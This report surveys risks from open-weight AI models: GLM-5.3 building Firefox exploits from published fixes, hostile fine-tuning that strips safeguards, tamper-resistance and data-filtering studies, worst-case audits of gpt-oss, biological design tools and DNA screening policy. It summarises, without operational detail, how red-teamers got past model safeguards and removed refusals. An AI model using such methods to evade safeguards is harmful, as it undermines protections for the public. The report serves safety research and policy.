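Access to the closed models that are best at exploiting flaws is limited. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A browser maker can make good use of such a model, but a local council probably cannot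 and benefits only when its suppliers send it fixes. Defenders outside the United States also depend on American permission, and in June 2026 an export directive led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5. Such an interruption leaves defenders less time to prepare but doesn't slow anyone who is training an open model.

Keeping attackers from misusing closed models depends on the models' safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of Anthropic's own Claude models. By December 2025, however, AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some took its experts many hours.

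Repairing software fast enough is the hardest condition to meet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla publishes the code for fixes to its Firefox browser before they ship. The model had up to 48 hours to work and was given only what was public on the day each Firefox version came out.

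GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including the preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the target, so a newcomer's first attack would cost more than $1,000. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar spending on attacks against Chrome achieved nothing.

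Once an open model can do this, the lag behind closed models no longer protects people who are slow to update. Their safety depends on how soon they install a fix after it becomes public. Defenders add to the problem when they use closed models to find flaws, because each flaw needs a fix, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw on machines that have not yet been updated. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow against an attack that takes two days.

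Most organisations update some of their software far less often than a browser. Suppose a fix is ready on the day a new closed model appears and organisations take *m* months on average to install it. If they install it at a steady rate, the share with the fix after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). The table gives that share when an open model catches up.

| Average time to install | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
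|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 6 months | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| 12 months | 28% | 44% | 57% |

These illustrative figures overstate the share of organisations protected in time, because they leave out the time it takes to find and write the fix. If the lag between open and closed models falls from ten months to four, it makes almost no difference to organisations that install fixes within about a month, but it halves the share protected in time among those that take a year.

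Supporters and critics of open release also disagree about the slow organisations. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument works best for software whose maker can update every copy at once. A hospital may have to wait months before it can take a scanner out of service to install a fix.

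## Safeguards designed to survive the release of weights

Organisations that are slow to install fixes would be safer if openly available models were less dangerous at release. In its post of 29 August 2025, the AI Security Institute most emphasised that developers can filter the training data and audit how the model behaves after being retrained as an attacker would, both before publishing the weights.

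### What still works after a download

AISI sorts its eleven techniques into those built into the model, those shipped alongside it and those that are part of the developer's procedures.

| Type | Technique | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | Filtering the training data | Works until someone retrains the model on the missing material |
| Built in | Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | A few minutes of retraining can undo current methods |
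| Built in | Marks that identify the model | Help to trace copies, though users can remove them with some effort |
| Shipped alongside | Watermarks and labels on outputs | Users can remove them |
| Shipped alongside | Content filters and monitoring tools | Users can switch them off, but they prevent accidents |
| Procedural | Full-access audit | Informs the decision to release, then ends |
| Procedural | Documentation | Still helps outside researchers |
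| Procedural | Staged release | Ends with full publication |
| Procedural | Checking who the users are | Ends with full publication |
| Procedural | Pulling and replacing a model | Slows new downloads only |
| Procedural | Withholding a high-risk model | Works for as long as the weights stay private |

Only data filtering and tamper-resistant fine-tuning limit what a determined stranger can do with a downloaded model. The UK AI Security Institute's ratings of safeguard techniques are its safeguards researchers' best guesses. The institute's list of red-team posts had not been revised by 23 November 2026.

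### Defences added after training

Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text and then train it further to refuse harmful requests. Tamper-resistant fine-tuning is meant to make these refusals hard to remove. Some methods simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material.

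These defences perform much better in their developers' own tests than in tests by other teams. Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report that their defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples.) Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

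In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added published defences. All 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the defences' failure on small models gives no reason to trust them on larger ones. The score does not show whether a harmful answer would work in practice.

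This is probably because later training changes how a model uses its knowledge much more than what it knows. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all of the text and others on a version without material relevant to biological threats.

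Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which the team compiled by running a language model over 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. About 92% of documents pass this stage. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, then checks the rest and rejects those it classifies as dangerous. Because it processes so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

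The team also tried a cruder filter that skips the classifier and rejects every document the blocklist flags. They used it on the main training text for all the filtered models, removing 8.42% of documents. The filtered models differed in the last phase of training, where the crude filter removed about 9% of documents and the two-stage filter about 5%. Much of what the crude filter discarded was harmless biology, though the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

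The study measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to biological threats, and nobody tried to make a weapon. The original test was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model is never shown the options side by side.

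They then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models protected by circuit breaking. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. This matters because ordinary users fine-tune models for their own purposes and can remove a safeguard by accident.

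### How much protection tenfold buys

According to AISI's summary of the result, filtering can be over ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. The figure describes how much retraining an attacker needs, not how dangerous the model is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the figure but relies on the same experiment.

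The attack was cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training material, since the test they used and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. That is a fair point about a lone amateur, but if one group pays for the material and shares the retrained model, others don't have to.

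A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. They argue that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. It is unknown how far that holds for a strong model that can search hundreds of papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models that lack dangerous knowledge are worse at finding and using such material than large models that have it.

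The other doubt is whether filtering works on much larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, and the largest open models have more than a hundred times as many parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026) report some encouraging results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

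### Measuring the worst case before release

A full-access audit includes retraining the model as an attacker would. Testing the model only in the form its developer intends to publish mostly measures how often it refuses requests, and an attacker would remove those refusals first.

OpenAI carried out such an audit of gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

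The team trained the model to research biology questions with a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's closed o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

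The comparison with other open models was closer. The retrained gpt-oss was about level with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 at spotting errors in protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model beat R1-0528 by three to five points. It clearly outperformed the open models on a new test of troubleshooting real laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available. The true lead was probably smaller, because they had retrained only their own model.

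The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, but its hacking barely improved. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private, but would soon attract attention on a live network.

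OpenAI was auditing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways a better-prepared attacker might do more, such as using more varied training data or restoring the documents OpenAI filtered out. They also advise developers to consider absolute risk, since small increases can compound even when a developer audits each model honestly.

The study also contains a warning about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did just as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing every flagged document, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues got a different result. Casper and colleagues suspect that such details matter a great deal, but developers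 rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to check.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

AISI's post names cyber attack alongside biological threats as a subject that developers could filter, but all of its experimental evidence comes from biology and related fields. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive hacking and defensive security as their example.

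O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general habits, such as using abusive language, that do not depend on precise knowledge. Dangerous biology involves many precise facts that a model cannot easily work out by reasoning, such as the conditions under which a particular experiment worked. Hacking also involves specialised facts, but much of it consists of reading code, noticing mistakes and trying things repeatedly, which a model learns from ordinary programming.

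OpenAI's test of gpt-oss supports this view. Most of the model's failures at hacking came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, not from a lack of security knowledge. Developers work hard to correct these faults because they also harm ordinary office and programming work, so a model could become much better at hacking without being trained on any more text about it.

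*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on filtering out cybersecurity knowledge. The researchers trained a model with removable modules, each of which learned mainly from text on one subject, such as virology, nuclear physics or cybersecurity. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering the training data would have, and the knowledge was harder to restore than after unlearning. A developer could in principle publish a model without its cybersecurity module and keep the complete version for vetted defenders.

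However, the cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. The model's core still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, and the hostile retraining used about half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*. The result shows that a developer can separate writing about security from other text, which is much easier than separating hacking from programming.

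Even a successful filter would not have stopped the attacks on Firefox that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3, because the model worked from Mozilla's published fixes. This is another case of a model using text supplied to it, and the weakness is worse for hacking than for biology because software makers regularly publish new material.

Filtering would also make models less useful to defenders. *CyberDualEval* (2026) points out that maintainers need the same help to diagnose a flaw that attackers need to exploit it. Hugging Face's staff used GLM 5.2 to investigate their break-in, and a model with no knowledge of attacks would have been of little use to them. Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, because strong coding ability is one of the main things customers pay for. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also notes this conflict. Filtering therefore looks promising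 for parts of biology but doubtful for hacking, where safety must depend more on audits and delayed release.

### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, often in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after hostile retraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot rely on undisclosed safeguards.

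At least one more developer, the American company Thinking Machines, reported a retraining test in 2026. It published the weights of its Inkling model in July. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations and a study in which the company retrained the model to comply with harmful requests. The retrained versions offered no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offer. This study was less demanding than the test by OpenAI, which also trained its model to be better at the dangerous tasks.

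Thinking Machines calls data filtering "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A developer that trains on other models' output has to filter that output as well as the text it collects itself. In *Inkling* (2026), Willison found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation of its training data.

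In China, Z.ai has endorsed much of AISI's approach. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI recommends filtering, full-access audits that include hostile retraining, and suspending a release when a model crosses a red line. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, who examined it under controlled conditions, then more widely through a service, and finally as downloadable weights. The model that everyone could then download was still capable of the Firefox attacks.

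Technical compromises between offering a model as a service and releasing it in full are not ready either. A developer could keep part of a model on its own computers and publish the rest, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Nobody knows how much a developer would have to hold back. Encryption that lets people run a model without seeing its weights works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Routine changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or compression, can remove the watermarks meant to identify its output. Companies also have little reason to pay for better methods, since enough retraining will defeat any safeguard in a published model.

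AISI's remaining option is to withhold a model that fails its audit. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised this as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for implementing it.

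## Biosecurity advisers on open biological and language models

Biosecurity advisers also worry about biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from biological data, such as genomes or protein structures, to predict or design biological parts. Research groups in dozens of countries make these tools and usually publish them for anyone to use, so a dangerous one is harder to withhold than a model of a kind that only a few large companies build.

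### Two routes to harm

A language model such as ChatGPT might lower the skill an attack requires by helping a person with little training to plan laboratory work, follow a procedure and find out why it failed. Some biological design tools could make deadlier attacks possible by helping a trained specialist to make an agent more dangerous than those found in nature. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes this distinction.

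| | Language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they might help | People with little laboratory training | Trained specialists |
| What they might add | Planning, explanation and troubleshooting | New or more harmful designs |
| Who makes the leading ones | A few large companies | Research groups in 24 countries |
| Usual safeguards | Refusals, and on closed models filters and monitoring | Rarely any |

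Publishing the weights of a strong language model gives up safeguards that have begun to work. Biological misuse is among the dangers that developers of closed models guard against most heavily. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, and its experts needed ten minutes to get round the first one's safeguards against biological misuse but more than seven hours for the second. Two systems are thin evidence of a trend, and the experts still got round the safeguards on both. But AISI saw much less progress in protecting open-weight models.

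Most biological design tools have no safeguards for open release to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any. Scientists publish their tools so that others can check and build on them, and few run a service through which they could monitor users. The tools are also much smaller than frontier language models. Many need only modest computing power and open data, so export restrictions on advanced chips may not affect them, as Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research organisation RAND Europe. GovAI doubts that rules based on the amount of computing used in training would identify the dangerous ones. A law written for frontier language models could miss design tools altogether, so Smith, Rose and colleagues treat them as a separate policy problem in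 *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

The two routes may not stay separate for long. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts that people will soon put biological questions to an AI agent, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, addresses the same subject in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). In December 2025 AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a common genetic-engineering task from online databases but struggled to complete the design, for example by joining the pieces in the wrong order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers have hardly studied how much easier a chat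 interface makes these tools for a novice to use.

### The Global Risk Index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. It is the most systematic attempt to find out which design tools are dangerous and how many of the dangerous ones anyone can download.

The team first defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering and vaccine design to the planning of experiments. By Zakaria's figures, they found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, gives the total as 1,107. The team shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier, then picked 57 to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities open to misuse. They assessed each tool's misusable capabilities,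 maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be reviewed case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The review reports that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and that 82.5% of all 57 had at least one open-source component.

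The figure of 61.5%, which appears often in discussions of open biological models, is based on only 13 tools, so reclassifying one would move it by about eight percentage points. Availability also counted towards the score, which made open tools more likely to be rated Red. The team chose the 57 tools for variety, so the percentages do not describe the thousand or so tools from which they were drawn. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* notes that the index does not name its finalists, so outsiders cannot easily check the ratings.

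The team also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it, a less quoted but more informative result. If developers were holding back their more dangerous work, the more dangerous tools would be harder to get. Some do, such as Google DeepMind, which gives only selected researchers access to its protein designer AlphaProteo, but the index suggests that this is not general practice.

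The index also suggests why a single government would struggle to change that practice. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before, and most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team examined them. Because any fixed list soon goes out of date, RAND is building an observatory to track new tools continuously. The public will get summaries, and only trusted governments will get detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tool before choosing how to release it.

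Zakaria recommends repeating the assessment periodically, testing the priority tools urgently and in more depth, funding safeguards and oversight, weighing costs against benefits, and coordinating internationally, but does not recommend ending open publication.

### What novices can do with a language model

AISI's results on language models look alarming on paper. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with relevant doctorates scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than these experts. On questions about failed experiments, experts averaged 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that.

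AISI also tested whether models help non-experts write the instructions for a virology procedure. Some participants used leading models, while others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the model group had.

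Someone with a feasible plan may still fail to carry out the experiment. AISI reports from internal studies that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation does not show that the model caused their success, because the keenest participants may have asked more questions and been more likely to succeed anyway.

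*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory experiment on whether language models help novices with such work, which found no clear benefit. The researchers, most of them at the American research group Active Site, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

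About four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group without it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but with so few finishers, the trial could also have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a plausible range from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and a six-point increase would nearly double the completion rate.

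Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* emphasizes instead that the group with AI had more success at 16 of the 17 steps, although the advantage was not statistically significant. The same people attempted all the steps, so a few able participants in the AI group could have raised its success rate at most of them. The fairest reading is that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but may have helped them somewhat.

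*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models did better on biosecurity-related work done entirely on a computer than novices with only the internet, and better even than experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI developer's test in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies, most of them small, had found little or no effect.

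The results are compatible if language models help much more with knowing what to do than with doing it. According to a co-author's reflections on the Active Site trial (METR, 2026), OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments. That uncertainty prompted the trial. Someone with good practical laboratory skills but no theoretical knowledge might gain more from a model than the trial's participants did.

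The main criticism of the trial is based on that possibility. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that beginners are the wrong people to test, because experts will get dangerous help from AI first and can do more with it. Scientists have not settled which group gains more. If experts do, a null result with novices is not very reassuring, and the two routes to harm look less distinct than they first did.

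The trial is also becoming dated. Its participants used the best closed models of mid-2025, and open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on general tests in 2026. Someone who downloads a leading open model in December 2026 therefore probably has a better assistant than anyone in the trial had, with safeguards that are much easier to remove. The trial is good evidence that language models had not made biological weapons easy for beginners by mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the next open release.

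### Leaving viral data out of biological models

The most common safeguard among developers of biological models has been to leave the most sensitive data out of training. Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, is the best-known example. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the published model did poorly on tests involving them.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that this exclusion was not enough by itself. In some cases further training quickly restored what the developers had left out, and some relevant knowledge may have been present in the model all along.

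Evo 2 alone could not show how much the exclusion had achieved, because there was no otherwise identical model trained with the viral data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study with several co-authors from AISI, made that comparison with a family of protein models. Leaving out viral data weakened the models on viral proteins and hardly affected them on others, and the effect grew with model size. However, anyone with modest computing resources and the relevant data could restore most of the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering makes retraining more expensive but does not prevent it.

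How much this matters depends on how useful the models are to an attacker, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that general biological models are still poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and do badly on cases unlike their training data. The experts it consulted saw steady refinement over the period but no fundamental shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many AI-generated designs fail when made in a laboratory. Researchers have used a biological model to generate the genome of a working virus, but the virus infects bacteria, not people.

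Filtering is still worth doing, since it only slightly reduces the model's performance on other tasks and stops a casual user from getting the excluded ability without extra work. But if a model would be too dangerous to publish without filtering, filtering cannot justify publishing it.

### Managed access and its critics

If filters do not last, developers can still choose who gets the tool. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* describes a range of options between fully open and fully closed, which it calls managed access. Under NTI's later framework, a developer assesses how dangerous the tool is, sets tiers of access to match, and checks that people who ask for the higher tiers have a legitimate purpose. A harmless tool can stay open to everyone, while a scientist who wants a riskier one might have to show an institutional affiliation or use it through a service.

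RAND has recommended similar measures. It held a workshop with NTI during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) discusses access controls, secure computing facilities and auditing. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a longer RAND study in August 2026 set out nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets, making weapon materials harder to get, and preparing health services so that an attack would achieve less.

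Scientists' main objection to restrictions is that the same tools and datasets drive medical research. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from a consortium of engineering biologists, credits the tools with speeding up the whole cycle of designing, building and testing. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, describes a vaccine that a Cambridge team designed entirely with AI. It also reports that the UK Health Security Agency uses biological AI tools to study drug-resistant tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might spread to people. A restriction that slowed such work would harm health, and even NTI, which promotes managed access, warns against undue constraints on science.

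Managed access is also difficult to administer. A company that sells access to a language model already has user accounts, staff and a legal department, but a university group that publishes a protein model has none of these for the purpose, and someone would have to pay for checking applicants. Applicants from poorer countries or little-known institutions would find it hardest to prove they are legitimate. Managed access is therefore most practical for a small number of tools, perhaps the equivalent of the index's 13 Reds, and impractical for a thousand. It would also do nothing about the eight Red tools that were already fully open, unless a new version were much more dangerous than the old one.

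Restricting access to biological data could limit what future AI tools can do. Data holders could leave most data open and require identity checks or a secure facility only for the most sensitive part. Maiwald and colleagues' result supports this approach, because restoring a filtered ability requires the missing data as well as computing power. But the approach works mainly for unpublished data. Sequences already in public databases are as hard to recall as published model weights, and scientists use those sequences to track outbreaks.

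### Checking DNA orders instead

Under synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order for laboratories compare each order with sequences of concern, check that the customer has a good reason for wanting it, and refuse or report suspicious orders. This safeguard applies at a later step than restrictions on models, so it works the same way whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. That is a considerable attraction for a government that cannot stop a foreign laboratory from publishing weights.

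Screening also appears to be good value. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis that put the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers add that free screening software has cut the cost of complying, and that a legal requirement would stop careless suppliers from undercutting careful ones. Such estimates depend on a guess about how often attacks would happen without screening, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

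Screening has gaps of its own. According to Zakaria, Microsoft researchers showed that some AI-designed sequences could pass the screening software then in use, which led its makers to develop better detection. So the design tools could weaken the very defence that would make their openness tolerable, and suppliers will have to keep updating it. A buyer may also order from a country with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements could spread abroad because suppliers everywhere want American customers. For now, though, the new American policy covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

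### What governments have adopted

British biosecurity policy has followed its advisers' advice on DNA and data but has not so far covered the release of models. In October 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which sets out what the government expects of anyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. The guidance is not legally binding, and DSIT and RAND Europe later surveyed users and suppliers to find out how many were following it.

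The Centre for Long-Term Resilience sits on the government's advisory panel on responsible innovation in engineering biology. In December 2025 it published a cost-benefit analysis of screening, and the department invited it to present the findings to officials and the panel, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

The 2023 Biological Security Strategy is the framework for UK policy in this area. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) acknowledged that advances in the life sciences give hostile states and groups new opportunities. A year later, ministers were considering legislation.

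| British measure | Position in late 2026 | Limit on publishing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Guidance since 2024; ministers are deciding whether to make it law | None |
| Safeguards for genomic data | Guidance for major data holders; may become law after a review | None, though it may restrict what developers can train on |
| Legislation on AI-enabled biological risks | Officials are studying the options | Undecided |
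| AI Biosecurity Lab | Launched in October 2026 | None |

The third row is the only one that could lead to a limit on release. In the July 2026 report, the government promised to look at ways to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities" when Parliament has time. That could include a rule on publishing design tools, but it could equally mean only screening. That government left office soon afterwards. Under its successor, unnamed people familiar with the matter described two options to Bloomberg, whose account appears in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One was to write DNA screening into existing law, and the other was to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genomic datasets. Neither option would stop anyone from publishing model weights.

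The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences against biological threats. Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the funders.

Britain's work with its allies has the same emphasis. Hopkins describes parallel efforts on DNA screening in the European Union and New Zealand, and British and EU officials have met to align their approaches more closely. Britain and Canada have paid for Interpol to train police to deal with biological incidents, and have helped African states join and apply the Biological Weapons Convention. The G7 now has a working group on biological weapons, which Britain proposed.

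Of these joint efforts, the Australia Group's work comes closest to addressing AI models themselves. The group is an informal body of states, including Australia, Canada and the EU's members, that coordinates export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Britain has presented a paper there on the risks from AI, to help the group decide how its controls should adapt. The July 2026 report mentions possible new controls on toxins, equipment and technologies, but none on model weights.

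## Intelligence services and defence ministries: public warnings and their own use of open models

British biosecurity policy has so far put no limit on publishing model weights. Intelligence services did not ask for one either in their best-known 2026 warnings about AI, as published or as the press reported them. Defence ministries have a reason to want weights published, because they need models that run on their own sealed-off networks.

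### What the Five Eyes agencies told business leaders

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. On 22 June 2026 its cyber security agencies addressed a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, to company leaders. Six officials signed it. Four head the national cyber security centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, each of which belongs to a signals intelligence agency. The other two came from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body that helps defend American networks.

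The agencies predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence within months, not years. They warn that AI already lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. They cite no tests, incidents or figures, so outsiders have to take the forecast largely on trust, although AISI's measurements a month later were consistent with it. The forecast of "months" is about how soon AI will change hacking, not how far open models lag behind closed ones.

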